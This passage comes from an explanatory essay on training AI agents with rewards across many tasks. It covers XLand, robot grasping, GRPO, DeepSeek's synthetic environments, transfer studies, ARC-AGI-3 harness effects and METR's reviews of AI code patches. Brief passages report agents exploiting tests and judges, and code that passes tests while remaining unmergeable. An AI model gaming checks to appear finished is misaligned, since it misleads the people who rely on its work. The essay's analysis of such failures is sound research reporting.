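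It also beat Gato on the Control Suite, but Gato had learned from a very different mixture of data, so that result is weak evidence about reward. The comparisons with cloning are stronger evidence. Together with the Atari results, they show that training on reward works better than copying when the recordings include a lot of poor play. The advantage should shrink if every recording is excellent, because there is less poor play to filter out. Springenberg and colleagues argue that this is rarely the case in robotics, since expert demonstrations are scarce and expensive.

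### Letting a program write the tasks

Atari and the Control Suite are fixed sets of tasks, each with a hand-written scoring rule. In *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021), DeepMind's Open-Ended Learning Team presented XLand, a simulated 3D world where a program generates the tasks and their rewards.

The program builds a landscape with coloured objects and makes a goal from simple relations such as "near", "on" and "see", which it can negate or join with "and" and "or". For example, an agent can meet one goal either by being near the purple cube or by putting the yellow sphere on the red floor. The goal "see the opponent, and don't let the opponent see you" produces a version of hide and seek. The reward is 1 on every step when the goal is true and 0 when it isn't. The simulator tracks where everything is, so it can score any goal in this small language without anybody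 writing a new rule.

In XLand, the agent receives the goal as an input together with its first-person view, so the reward is task-conditioned. The task input has a grammar, so the agent can receive a new goal made of familiar parts. *From Pixels to Digital Agents* (Luo, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of reinforcement learning environments, separates the environment, which fixes what can happen, from the task, which adds a reward, a starting position and a time limit. A single environment can therefore support any number of tasks.

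An agent learns nothing from a task it always solves or never solves, so the training system filtered out tasks that were too easy or too hard for the agent at that stage. The team also faced a version of the scale problem, because a good score on one task could be terrible on another. They adjusted each score for what was achievable on that task, and compared agents across the whole range from their worst tasks to their best rather than by a single average.

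Each agent in the final generation trained on about 3.4 million tasks. It earned some reward on every held-out task that a person could solve. It also did well at hide and seek, capture the flag and tag, which the team had kept out of training.

Earning "some reward" is easy, because an agent can do it by meeting the goal briefly and by accident. The team saw agents move objects around until the goal happened to be met. Some complicated new tasks required more training, but about half an hour was enough for the agents to make progress where an agent starting from scratch learned nothing.

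XLand is better evidence for "reward is enough" than Atari is. The team reported that agents experimented and used objects as tools, although they weren't rewarded for either and had no human demonstrations. But people designed the goal language and the system that chose the tasks. XLand also rewards a different goal in each task, whereas the pebble collector has one reward for its whole life.

DeepMind's Adaptive Agent, described in *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023), tackles tasks whose rules it doesn't know. In an extended version of XLand, bringing two objects together can turn them into a third, and the agent may not know which pairs do this. It gets several attempts at the same task and remembers the earlier ones. Training rewards it across the attempts, so it can earn more overall by using the first one to find out how things work.

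After training, the network's weights stay fixed, and the agent adapts by using its memory. On hand-designed held-out tasks, its scores improved from one attempt to the next about as quickly as people's did. It failed at some tasks, including a few that people could solve. This is much closer to learning a new task from experience than Gato came. But the new tasks all used the same kinds of objects and goals as the training tasks, and the agent's ability to adapt came from training on a vast number of related tasks.

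### One robot hand and ten objects

Robot researchers often train specialists with rewards and then train one network to imitate them, much as DeepMind did with Gato. In *UniDex-ViTac*, Lee, Heo and Yang (2026) compared this method with training one agent on all the rewards at once. Their robot, an arm with a four-fingered hand, has to grasp an object, lift it 20 cm and hold it for three seconds.

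The reward is more complicated than the test. It is a weighted sum that gives the robot credit for matching the movements of the object, fingertips and wrist in a human demonstration, adds credit for each finger in contact, and subtracts penalties for hard impacts and fast joint movements. The specialists learned small corrections that made the human movements work for a robot.

| Policy | What it learned from | What it knows while acting | Success in simulation |
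|---|---|---|---|
| Ten specialists | Reward for one object each | Object's exact position, mass and friction; human movement to follow | 94.3% |
| One joint agent | Rewards for all ten objects | The same | 56.0% |
| One distilled generalist | 10,000 recordings of specialists' successes | Depth-camera points, joint positions, touch | 68.3% |

The 26-point gap between the specialists and the distilled generalist has at least two causes. The generalist had to handle ten objects with one network, and it lacked the specialists' privileged information about exactly where the object was and how a person had moved. A real robot would also lack this information.

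The specialists and the joint agent are easier to compare because they had the same information, the same kind of reward and the same total amount of training. The ten specialists had 1,000 updates each and the joint agent had 10,000, all with 8,192 simulations running in parallel. The joint agent still finished 38 points behind. However, its 56.0% was measured at the end of its training run, while the other two figures come from a final evaluation with 500 attempts per object. The joint agent also had to handle all ten objects with a network the size of one specialist's.

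Copying appears to beat joint reward training by 12 points, but I would not treat this as a general result because the lead depends on the details.

Without touch, the distilled generalist scored 55.5%, about the same as the joint agent. A version given touch and the object's true position scored 58.4%. Two other network designs, trained to copy the same recordings using the object's true position but not touch, scored 45.2% and 20.2%. The network design and sensors mattered at least as much as whether the agent was trained on reward or by copying.

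The distilled generalist then worked on a real robot without any real-world training. It succeeded in 42 of 60 attempts with objects it had trained on and 31 of 50 with new ones, including a coffee can and a wine cup. All the attempts tested one skill, grasping and lifting.

### Why tasks interfere

Luo and colleagues trace positive transfer to sub-skills that tasks share, and negative transfer to tasks that pull the network's weights in conflicting directions.

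A network with only two weights is enough to show both. Suppose the best small change for lifting a mug is (1, 0), meaning "raise the first weight and leave the second alone", and the best change for lifting a drill is (−3, 1). Joint training adds them together to get (−2, 1). To estimate the effect on a task, multiply the matching numbers and add. For the mug this gives

(1 × −2) + (0 × 1) = −2,

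so the robot gets worse at lifting mugs. For the drill it gives (−3 × −2) + (1 × 1) = 7, a large improvement.

Dividing the drill's rewards by 3 changes its contribution to (−1, 1/3). The sum is now (0, 1/3), so training no longer makes the robot worse at lifting the mug, but it doesn't make it better either. If the best change for the drill were (3, 1) instead, the sum before rescaling would be (4, 1), and performance on the mug would improve by 4, compared with 1 from training on the mug alone.

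PopArt can stop a high-scoring task from dominating training, but it can't resolve conflicts between tasks. To learn conflicting tasks, the network needs some way to tell them apart and enough capacity to treat them differently.

Different scales can also cause problems in the critic. In *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement*, Korniak, Bagatella and colleagues (2026) found that critics that predict a distribution of returns, instead of one average, worked poorly across many tasks. They suspect that the distributions differ too much from task to task. The critic in the 2024 DeepMind system also predicted a distribution and worked well, so the problem isn't universal.

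### When practice on some tasks improves others

Korniak and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether online reinforcement learning on many robot tasks also helps with tasks outside the training set. They started with π0.5, a robot model that takes images and a written command and outputs movements. Each task was to pick up a household object in a simulated home, and the training sets had 1, 4, 16, 64 and 144 tasks. The largest set had 12 kinds of object in 12 scenes each. Before the new training, π0.5 succeeded about 30% of the time.

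The robot practised for 10 rounds, with 20 attempts per task in each round, which comes to 28,800 attempts for the largest set. The researchers compared three ways of learning from this practice:

- *Copying successes* trains the policy to imitate its own successful attempts. Reward serves only as a filter, much as it did for Gato.
- *Choosing with a critic* leaves the policy unchanged. The policy proposes 32 possible movements, and the robot carries out the one with the highest forecast.
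- *Training on a critic* changes the policy so that it produces movements with higher forecasts.

On the training tasks, all three methods improved on the original model. With several tasks, training on a critic beat copying successes by 43 to 50 percentage points, and choosing with a critic beat it by 15 to 21. One likely reason for the gap is that a critic also learns from failed attempts, which copying successes discards. This is further evidence for reward over imitation, though each method's practice data came from its own policy, so the methods had equal budgets but not identical data.

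Results on new tasks depended on how many tasks the robot had practised. After practising only one task, it was worse than the original model at picking up unfamiliar objects. With more tasks, the methods that used a critic gained up to 58 points over the original model on familiar objects in new scenes, and up to 39 points on new objects. The gains from copying successful attempts carried over much less.

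The kind of variety in the training also mattered. Practising with one object in 16 scenes barely helped with new objects, while practising with eight objects, each in a single scene, helped with both new objects and new scenes. A new object may need a different grip, whereas a new scene, such as another kitchen, mostly just looks different.

Practising with one object helped most with similar objects. The robot got better at picking up forks and knives after practising with spatulas, which need a similar grasp. For wine bottles, using a critic to choose actions raised the success rate from 24% to 44%, mainly when the training set grew to include soap dispensers and salt shakers. Training the policy on a critic was the best method overall, but it left the robot well below the original model on wine bottles. Changing the policy can evidently damage existing skills even while average performance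 improves.

Specialists stayed slightly ahead on the training tasks, as they did in the Atari and robot-hand studies. But one joint training run on 16 tasks needed 2.9 times fewer steps than 16 separate runs with the same amount of data, for a similar improvement.

The gains disappeared when the tasks had less in common. In LIBERO, a set of robot tasks with very different goals and movements, practice on up to 64 tasks didn't improve performance on held-out tasks. Copying successes made the robot substantially worse at the held-out tasks, while choosing with a critic did little harm. Even on the 64 training tasks, choosing with a critic barely improved on the original model.

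These experiments were all in simulation, and they depended on earlier imitation. Korniak and colleagues chose tasks that π0.5 could already partly do before the practice began, because without some early successes the robot would face sparse rewards.

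## Language-model agents trained on rewards from many environments

AI companies train language models in the same order as these robots, with imitation first and rewards later, but on a far larger scale. In *pretraining*, a model learns to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text. Its developers then usually train it to copy example answers, which is behaviour cloning, and finish with reinforcement learning on tasks such as fixing a bug or answering a question from web searches. In these tasks the model acts as an agent. It writes a command, software runs it, and the model reads the result before writing the next one.

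Where developers can, they take the reward from a *verifier*, a program that checks whether the agent completed the task. In one task from *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), a technical report from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, the agent has to plan a three-day trip from Hangzhou without repeating any city, hotel, attraction or restaurant. If the second night's hotel costs 800 yuan or more, that day's two meals must cost under 350 yuan in total, both restaurants need at least 4.0 stars, and the afternoon's ticket must cost less than 120 yuan. The rules are looser for cheaper hotels. A short program can check a plan almost instantly, even though finding one that fits takes a lot of searching.

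This is a task-conditioned reward. *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (Xi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) defines the reward as a function of the instruction and the state, just as Zhu's r_g depends on the task g. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) defines a task as a problem, an environment and a verification system, so every new task has its own scoring rule. For requests that no program can check, such as general questions and writing, DeepSeek-V3.2's reward came from a learned evaluator, a second model that scores each answer against a list of criteria called a *rubric*. The recipe has no single, unchanging reward like the pebble collector's.

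Even when a task's answer can be checked, the reward depends on more than correctness. DeepSeek adds a penalty for long answers and a reward for sticking to one language, so someone had to decide how to weigh length against accuracy. It also trained an experimental version, Speciale, on reasoning problems alone and with a weaker length penalty. Speciale scored 96.0% on a 2025 mathematics competition, against 93.1% for the standard model, but used about 23,000 tokens per problem instead of 16,000. The two models' training data also differed, so the penalty may not explain the whole gap.

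### One update, worked through

DeepSeek's training method is *group-relative policy optimisation*, or GRPO. In its usual form, one update goes like this:

1. The model attempts the same task several times, say four.
2. The verifier scores the attempts 1, 0, 0 and 1.
3. The program subtracts the group's average from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation. Both are 0.5 here, so the results, called *advantages*, are +1, −1, −1 and +1.
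4. Training makes every token the model wrote in the first and last attempts more likely, and every token it wrote in the other two less likely.

The method needs no critic, because the other attempts at the same task show what score to expect. It also limits how much one update can change the model. With a typical limit of 20%, if a token had a probability of 0.50, training stops rewarding increases above 0.60 when the attempt succeeded, or decreases below 0.40 when it failed. Many versions also penalise the model for drifting from an earlier copy of itself, though DeepSeek found that a weak penalty, or none, could work better for mathematics.

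If the task instead gave 100 points for success, the scores would be 100, 0, 0 and 100, the average and the standard deviation would both be 50, and the advantages would again be +1, −1, −1 and +1. The size of a task's reward therefore does not affect its influence on the network. PopArt did something similar for Atari with a running estimate for each game, whereas GRPO rescales each group of attempts separately.

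Scores of 0.51, 0.49, 0.49 and 0.51 also give advantages of +1 and −1, so a trivial difference in quality counts as much as the difference between success and failure. If all four scores are equal, every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from the task. This often happens with hard tasks, since a model that succeeds 1% of the time has only about an 8% chance of at least one success in eight attempts.

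DeepSeek-V3.2 used a version that subtracts the average but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. The advantages are then ±0.5 in the first case and ±50 in the second, so the difference in scale comes back. This doesn't matter if every verifier gives rewards between 0 and 1, but the designers have to ensure that. AgentRL, a 2025 system that trained one agent across five domains, handles the problem with "task advantage normalization", according to *SPADE* (2026).

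Rescaling doesn't settle how much each kind of task should count, either. If every task has the same influence, the kinds with the most tasks dominate. DeepSeek-V3.2 had these agent tasks:

| Kind of task | Number of tasks | Environment |
|---|---|---|
| Searching the web | 50,275 | Real search tools |
| Fixing software | 24,667 | Real code projects |
| Solving problems by running code | 5,908 | Real code notebooks |
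| General tasks, such as planning a trip | 4,417 | 1,827 synthetic environments |

If training drew evenly from this list, 59% of the agent's practice would be web searching and 5% would be general tasks.

### Building environments by the thousand

DeepSeek had an agent write 1,827 environments and their verifiers, because writing that many by hand would be impractical. The agent fills a database with information from the internet and writes tools for looking things up in it. It then invents a simple task and writes one program to solve it and another to check the solution. If the solution fails the check, the agent revises the programs until it passes. The agent then repeatedly makes the task harder, adding tools when it needs them.

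DeepSeek then discarded every task that its model failed in all 100 attempts. The remaining tasks were still difficult. On a sample of 50 of them, an earlier DeepSeek model got 12% right on the first try and GPT-5 got 62%.

For software tasks, DeepSeek built environments from bug reports on GitHub and the fixes programmers had written. It accepted an environment only if the fix made at least one failing test pass and didn't break any passing tests. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* adds a review in which several agents attempt each new task and another agent reads their attempts to look for factual errors, mismatches between the instructions and the scoring, and ways to cheat. Some of the tasks also recreate failures that DeepSeek's employees had reported.

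Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, supports this kind of training with an argument similar to the one about the pebble collector. *Kimi Researcher* argues that an agent rewarded for correct solutions learns planning, perception and tool use together, without a hand-written workflow for each, and that demonstrations go out of date when the tools change. Moonshot's *Kimi K2.5* (2026) extends the approach to images, using reinforcement learning on text and vision together.

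Most of the evidence that more environments help comes from the people who build them. In *Agent-World* (2026), the average score in four test domains rose from 18.4% with no training environments to 38.5% with 1,978. About half of the increase came from one domain, web search, where the score rose from 7% to 47%. The gains became smaller after 500 environments.

*EnvFactory* (2026) also reports diminishing returns, based on a larger gain from 50 to 75 environments than from 75 to 85. But the first step added 25 environments and the second added 10, so the second gain should be smaller even if every environment is equally useful.

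Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Agent World Model*, trained agents in 1,000 synthetic environments and reported strong results on three benchmarks not used in training. *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (2026) tested the effect of variety while keeping the number of problems fixed at 20,000. Using four kinds of coding exercise instead of one improved results on mathematics tests, which were outside the training domain.

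DeepSeek's own comparison is further evidence that variety matters. Reinforcement learning on the synthetic general tasks alone substantially improved the model on three outside benchmarks of tool use. An earlier model, trained with rewards only on code and search, showed no improvement on those benchmarks, so its training evidently didn't carry over to unfamiliar tools.

### Specialists again

DeepSeek-V3.2 learned partly from rewards and partly by imitating specialist models. DeepSeek first trained separate specialists in six domains, including mathematics, programming and search, each with a large amount of reinforcement learning. Training the final model on data the specialists produced brought it almost up to their level, and reinforcement learning on all the domains together then closed the remaining gap.

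*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) dropped that joint stage. It still trains specialists on rewards for their own domains, but it combines them by *on-policy distillation*, in which the student model generates its own answers and learns to match the probabilities that the specialists would give to each token. This stage resembles Gato's training, except that Gato copied recordings. Learning from its own attempts gives the student feedback from the specialists on its own mistakes, so it has a better chance of learning to recover from them.

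A leading developer therefore had a working method for training one network on many rewards at once, but replaced it with copying. This shows that developers can build a broad agent without training the final network to maximise the combined reward. It doesn't show that joint reward training fails, since that method had worked well enough in V3.2.

### Transfer within one kind of environment

Developers change many things between one model and the next, so smaller controlled studies are better for measuring transfer. In *A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-Turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, Wang and Ammanabrolu (2025) used ALFWorld, a simulated household that the agent explores through text. A typical task is to heat an apple and put it in the fridge. Their model couldn't do any tasks at first, so they trained it on 300 demonstrations before giving it any rewards.

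They then trained separate agents on 1,000 tasks each. One agent practised only "pick and place" tasks, which involve finding an object and putting it somewhere. Another practised four other types, and a third practised all six.

| Training tasks | Success on pick and place | Success on all six types |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 44% | 47% |
| Pick and place | 63% | 59% |
| Four other types | 82% | 80% |
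| All six types | 76% | 74% |

The agent that practised the other four task types beat the pick-and-place specialist at pick and place by 19 points. (The paper lists the four types in two slightly different ways, but neither list includes pick and place.) This makes sense because the harder tasks include the easier one. To heat an apple and put it in the fridge, the agent has to learn to use a microwave, which the specialist doesn't, but it also has to find the apple, pick it up and put it down.

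The specialist also improved by 12 points on the full set of tasks, but that set includes pick and place. If the six types were equally common in the test, it would have improved by an average of about 10.6 points on the other five. With only 100 test tasks, a score near 60% has a standard error of about 5 points, so luck could account for part of a gain this size, though it is a less plausible explanation for the 19-point lead.

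Wang and Ammanabrolu ran a similar test with the language model Qwen3-8B on SWE-Gym, a collection of real programming problems. They trained one agent on 90 problems from a single project, a library that imitates Amazon's cloud services. They trained a second agent on 90 problems as well, 18 from that project and 72 from four others.

| Training problems | Score on the one project | Score on all five projects |
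|---|---|---|
| None | 9% | 4% |
| 90 from one project | 28% | 11% |
| 18 from each of five projects | 37% | 22% |

Mixed training again beat the specialist, though it used only a fifth as many problems from the specialist's project. The specialist gained 7 points across all five projects, which works out to only about 4 points on the four it hadn't seen, if the projects were equally common. Because the test had only 25 problems, that is almost no evidence of transfer to new projects.

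Mixed training made Gato worse at Atari, but the tasks in these mixtures resemble one another much more than Atari resembles image captioning. Every ALFWorld task, for example, takes place in the same sort of house and uses the same commands.

### Transfer to a different environment

Xi and colleagues tested agents in new environments where the commands also change. They trained two language models, with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters, each in one of five text environments, then tested it in the other four without further training. The table gives the larger model's gains in percentage points.

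| Training environment | Gain there | Average gain in the other four |
|---|---|---|
| WebShop (online shopping) | +57.9 | +4.8 |
| SearchQA (questions, with a search engine) | +14.9 | +5.9 |
| TextCraft (making items in a text version of Minecraft) | +47.3 | +6.7 |
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | +65.4 | +3.1 |
| BabyAI (instructions in a grid of rooms) | +21.8 | −3.2 |

Training the larger model in one environment improved its performance in an unfamiliar one in 15 of 20 pairings, but the average gain was only 3.4 points, and 3.3 for the smaller model. Testing these agents only in their training environments would have given a very misleading picture of how general they were.

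Training on SearchQA raised the larger model's WebShop score by 18.5 points, the best transfer result, because both environments require the agent to search for something and pick the right result. The trained model searched for the key details of a shopping request, while the untrained one tended to paste the whole request into the search box.

The worst case was training on BabyAI, which cut the agent's WebShop score from 28.6% to 10.3%. BabyAI gives the agent a list of allowed actions at every step. Xi and colleagues think the agent came to depend on that list and could no longer act well without it. BabyAI's reward didn't penalize this dependence, because relying on the list works well there.

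Harder tasks were much less of an obstacle than unfamiliar environments. When the larger model trained only on easy WebShop tasks, its score on hard ones rose by 60 points. Agents adapt poorly to an environment that doesn't explain their errors. ALFWorld returns "Nothing happens" for every invalid command, and several agents trained in other environments did worse there than before training. An agent trained in ALFWorld got stuck in SearchQA, where it repeated almost the same search until it failed.

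Training in several environments worked better. An agent trained on WebShop and then TextCraft scored 82.5% on TextCraft, slightly above the 80.9% of an agent trained only on TextCraft, and its WebShop score barely changed. An agent trained in all five environments in sequence did about as well as one trained on all five at once. So one network can learn these skills with little interference, although training on BabyAI after WebShop still hurt WebShop performance. These results don't show that the agent could handle a sixth environment.

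*Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (2026) found similarly uneven results for agents that adapt while in use. Memories from three other benchmarks helped them with software problems but hurt them on the AppWorld benchmark. *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (2026) concludes that designers should maximise average performance over many environments, because adding tasks inside one environment doesn't generally train an agent to adapt to another. The ALFWorld and BabyAI results fit that conclusion well, though the average still depends on which environments the designers include.

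### When a model gives the score

Verifiers work only for tasks whose results can be checked. A *general reward model* is trained to score responses to almost any request, which makes it the closest thing to a universal reward function in current practice.

Moonshot's Kimi K2 uses both kinds of reward. According to *Read on Kimi-K2* (2025), answers to mathematics, coding and logic problems receive a pass or a fail. For subjective tasks such as creative writing, the model compares pairs of its own answers using internal rubrics. This method can score anything the model can write, but the model's biases also affect the scores, so if it rates clichés as good prose, training will reward them.

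Rubrics are an attempt to make such judgements more specific, and a model can write those too. *IterSynth* (2026) describes how its creators did this for a search agent with two roles, one that plans the search and one that combines the findings:

1. They ran the agent on long search questions and collected 20 pairs of attempts, each with one good and one bad attempt.
2. Claude, Anthropic's language model, compared the attempts in each pair and listed what the good one had done better, separately for each role.
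3. Claude then merged the 20 lists for each role into a rubric of at most five items.

The rubric describes what separated good attempts from bad ones in 20 cases. Someone still needed a way to tell which attempts were good, and the rubric might need a sixth item for a new kind of question.

Wang and Ammanabrolu compared verifiers and judges on SWE-Gym by training the same model with four rewards. Two came from the real software tests, and two from models that wrote their own tests and used them to score the agent's code.

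| Reward | Success after training |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 4% |
| Real tests: 1 if all pass, otherwise 0 | 4.2% |
| Real tests: share that pass | 22% |
| Tests written by CodeRM-8B | 7.2% |
| Tests written by GPT-4.1 | 9.3% |

The real tests worked far better than the judges when the agent got partial credit, so Wang and Ammanabrolu advise developers to use real tests where they exist. GPT-4.1 was not a recent model when they published, so a better judge might narrow the gap.

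The all-or-nothing reward is the most accurate statement of the goal in the table, yet it taught the agent almost nothing. GRPO explains why. With a 4% success rate and four attempts per group, about 85% of groups contain no success at all, so every advantage is 0. A fallible judge that gives partial credit at least tells the agent which failure was less bad. (The small differences mean little with 25 test problems, so the two judges may be equally good.)

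Partial credit rewards something slightly different from what the designers want, since a program that passes 90% of its tests may be useless. Agents can also exploit real tests, not only judges.

SIMA 2, which Google DeepMind presented in 2025, is an agent built on Google's Gemini model that plays 3D video games, where verifiers are scarce. It first learns from human demonstrations. A Gemini model then sets it tasks in a game and acts as a judge, scoring its attempts, and the agent learns from this experience.

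Unlike XLand, most video games have no built-in check for an instruction such as "build a shelter by the river", so using a model to judge the play can spare a person from scoring every attempt. In principle, this reward covers anything that Gemini can describe and recognise. But Gemini powers both the player and the judge, so the judge may overlook a mistake for the same reason the player made it. Higher scores from Gemini are therefore good evidence of skill only if they match human judgments or results from the game itself.

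### How much of this is due to reward?

Pretraining exposes a language model to text about kitchens, shops and programming before it receives any reward. This makes it hard to tell how much of an agent's range of skills came from the rewards.

DeepSeek kept only the synthetic tasks that its model could already solve at least once in 100 tries. Before reinforcement learning, it also used instructions to get the model to reason while using tools, so that the model would occasionally produce the behaviour that the rewards were meant to reinforce. DeepSeek spent more than 10% as much on reinforcement learning as on pretraining, which is a lot by earlier standards but still suggests that pretraining on prediction took most of the computing.

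The starting model strongly affects how well the trained agent performs. Wang and Ammanabrolu used rewards to train two sizes of the same language model on TextWorld, a set of text adventures. The 7-billion-parameter model already won 65% of small quests before this training and won 98% afterward, while the 1.5-billion-parameter model went from 15% to 80%. On larger quests, the larger model improved from 28% to 72% and the smaller one from 1% to 59%.

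In this experiment, most of the transfer to harder quests seems to have come from imitating demonstrations. After practising 5,000 small quests for rewards, the smaller model won 88% of small quests but only 12% of larger ones. When it learned from 60 demonstrations and practised 400 quests, it won 85% of the small quests and 59% of the larger ones. Wang and Ammanabrolu conclude that reinforcement learning is essential for harder tasks. The evidence for this is weak, because training on 100 demonstrations without rewards gave a 55% win rate on the larger quests, and a 4-point difference over 100 tests could easily be chance.

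Imitation can interfere with later learning from rewards in a different environment. When Wang and Ammanabrolu trained a model on ALFWorld demonstrations and then used rewards to teach it TextWorld, its performance collapsed. The same happened when they swapped the two environments. They think the habits from one environment conflicted with what the other required.

Training a network with random weights on the same rewards would better isolate the effect of reward, but that network would write gibberish and almost never earn a reward. XLand's agents learned from rewards without any text, in a world where every button press does something. Although they can't fix software, they are better evidence about what reward can do on its own.

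Reinforcement learning may add new abilities or just make existing ones more reliable. Suppose a model solves a problem 5% of the time before training and 60% of the time afterwards. With 50 attempts, the original model would have about a 92% chance of solving it at least once, so the higher success rate doesn't by itself show a new skill. Researchers therefore usually give both models many attempts at each problem and count how many problems each one solves at least once. If the original model solves about as many as the trained one, training mostly made existing abilities more reliable.

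*What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) ran this test on several models and three training algorithms. The agents trained on rewards stayed ahead of the original models as the number of attempts grew, on tasks including a small grid game and multi-step coding problems. This is decent evidence that the training added abilities the original models lacked, at least within the number of attempts tested.

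## Tests on goals that have no ready-made score

The household tasks in ALFWorld, the Atari games and the software problems in SWE-Gym all came with a score. Many other goals don't have one. People tend to call these goals "open-ended", a term that covers three different difficulties.

Sometimes the goal exists but nobody tells the agent what it is, as when a robot in an unfamiliar kitchen has to work out where the owner keeps the cups. Sometimes people can recognise success but can't specify it beforehand, as with a kitchen that people like to cook in. And sometimes the goals worth pursuing haven't been discovered yet, just as nobody could have asked for a better mayonnaise before mayonnaise existed.

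The owner could write a complete test for where the cups go ("mugs on the left-hand shelf"), so placing them isn't strictly an open-ended goal, even though the robot hasn't seen the test.

### Games with hidden rules

*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) presents 135 small puzzle games that test whether an agent can work out a goal for itself. The agent sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. Depending on the game, it can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell, and nothing changes until it acts. The instructions begin "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win." They don't explain what the keys do or what counts as winning.

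*Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026) describes one of the games, FT09. The screen shows small patterned tiles among plain ones. The patterns specify which neighbouring tiles must match a reference colour and which must differ from it, but the agent has to discover this by clicking and seeing what happens.

The foundation's rule was that, apart from the easy opening levels, an agent pressing buttons at random should solve a level no more than once in 10,000 attempts, so the sparse-reward problem arises here too.

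The score depends on how many actions the agent needs. If a typical successful human takes h actions to finish a level and the agent takes a, the agent gets (h/a)², with a small bonus for beating the human. Ten actions against a hundred gives 1%. Unfinished levels score zero, and later levels count for more. Suppose a game has five levels, with weights from 1 to 5, and the agent matches people on the first two, takes twice as many actions on the third, and then gets stuck. Its score is

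(1 × 1 + 2 × 1 + 3 × 0.25) / 15 = 25%.

The foundation says that humans can solve 100% of the games. Ten members of the public tried each one, and the foundation kept a game only if at least two of them finished every level. So the claim means that some untrained people can solve each game, but a typical person might well fail several.

The best model at launch, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%, according to the April revision of *ARC-AGI-3*. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored either 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the *harness*, the software that passes the game to the model and the model's moves back to the game. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives both sets of results:

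| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The harnesses differ in what the model remembers. With the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and compresses long conversations to fit the context window. The choice of harness affected the score more than the amount of reasoning did. Astra with the adapter and no reasoning beat Astra with the Standard harness and maximum reasoning by 34 points, according to TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. OpenAI had already reported the same effect with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026).

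On the Standard harness, Sol scored 7.8% and Astra scored 62.7%, a very large jump. Many people instead compared Sol's 7.8% with Astra's 99.9%, which is unfair because the 99.9% came from a different harness.

The 99.9% score is still legitimate, because the adapter supplies memory but no hints about the games. Hand-built harnesses are more suspect, because they can contain strategies that people worked out. Researchers designed some around three of the public games, and the foundation then tested them on the full public set, which the researchers hadn't seen. With a harness from Duke University, Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game but stayed at 0% on another, so success with such a harness on one game doesn't reliably predict success on the next. Astra, with the adapter and maximum reasoning, also used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, which rules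 out brute force. This evidence suggests that a lack of instructions is no longer much of an obstacle in small, orderly environments.

However, a program still checks every level for a win, and the agent can see when it has moved up a level. After the first success, it has an example of what winning looks like. Formally, this is a task-conditioned reward whose task input the designers hide from the agent. A developer could therefore generate thousands of similar games and train a model on the wins. The foundation believes something like this happened with its two earlier benchmarks, by accident or on purpose, because Google's Gemini 3 used their colour numbering in its reasoning although nobody had mentioned it. To make this harder, the foundation keeps most of the new games private and deliberately made the private games unlike the public ones.

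ARC Prize describes the games as having "deterministic, closed-ended mechanics and goals" and says they don't represent the open-endedness of the real world. It doesn't claim that Astra's score carries over to open-ended goals.

### Software that passes its tests

Programmers can recognise good code without being able to list in advance everything that makes it good. The tests they write cover part of what they want. METR, an organisation that measures what AI agents can do, has twice compared test results with programmers' own judgements of code.

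In METR's *Research Update* (2025), an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. These tasks had taken the projects' developers 1.3 hours on average. The agent's code passed all the developers' tests 38% of the time. METR's staff then read 15 of the submissions closely and judged that none was ready to be merged into the project.

Four of those 15 had passed every test. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, and one had a fault in its main function that the tests had missed. METR estimated that a person would need about 26 minutes to fix each one, a third of the time the original job took. The agent had therefore done something useful, but passing the tests made its work look more finished than it was.

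This was a small study, and METR's staff were guessing what the projects would accept. In METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four active maintainers, who decide what goes into a project, reviewed 296 patches by AI agents without knowing who or what had written them. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a popular set of 500 real software problems with automatic tests.

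Maintainers disagree with each other and with their own earlier decisions, so METR also had them review 47 human-written patches that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these. METR divided every agent's acceptance rate by that figure, so a raw rate of 34% would become 50%. Even after this correction, maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI patches that passed the tests. The adjusted acceptance rate was about 24 percentage points below the automatic score.

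Some of the rejected patches were merely untidy, but others broke different parts of the program or didn't fix the problem. The opposite error, where the tests failed a patch that a maintainer would have accepted, was rare. METR checked 27 problems and found it in one.

Agents may still be able to write acceptable code despite these results. They had one attempt, while a human programmer usually gets comments and tries again, and METR expects that better instructions would fix many of the faults. The newest models in the study were GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the gap may be smaller now. METR also found that test scores were rising faster than maintainers' acceptance, but it calls this evidence weak, and the difference was much smaller when it counted only models that led the field when released.

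People can write better tests to some extent, as a defender of the single reward might reply. Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* describes a benchmark in which more than 20 maintainers helped turn their standards into detailed scoring criteria. The company says this cut the rate of wrongly accepted solutions by 81% compared with SWE-Bench Pro, another set of software problems. But it took 40 hours of work per task, or about 4,000 hours for the hardest hundred. Specifying quality in advance takes far more work than recognising it afterwards, and the criteria for one task don't cover the next.

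As a cheaper option, METR suggests training a model to judge the qualities that tests miss. If such judges work well, the gap between test results and maintainers' judgments is a temporary problem. Otherwise, agents that learn mainly from tests may keep improving only at the part of the job that tests measure.

### Research questions without a metric

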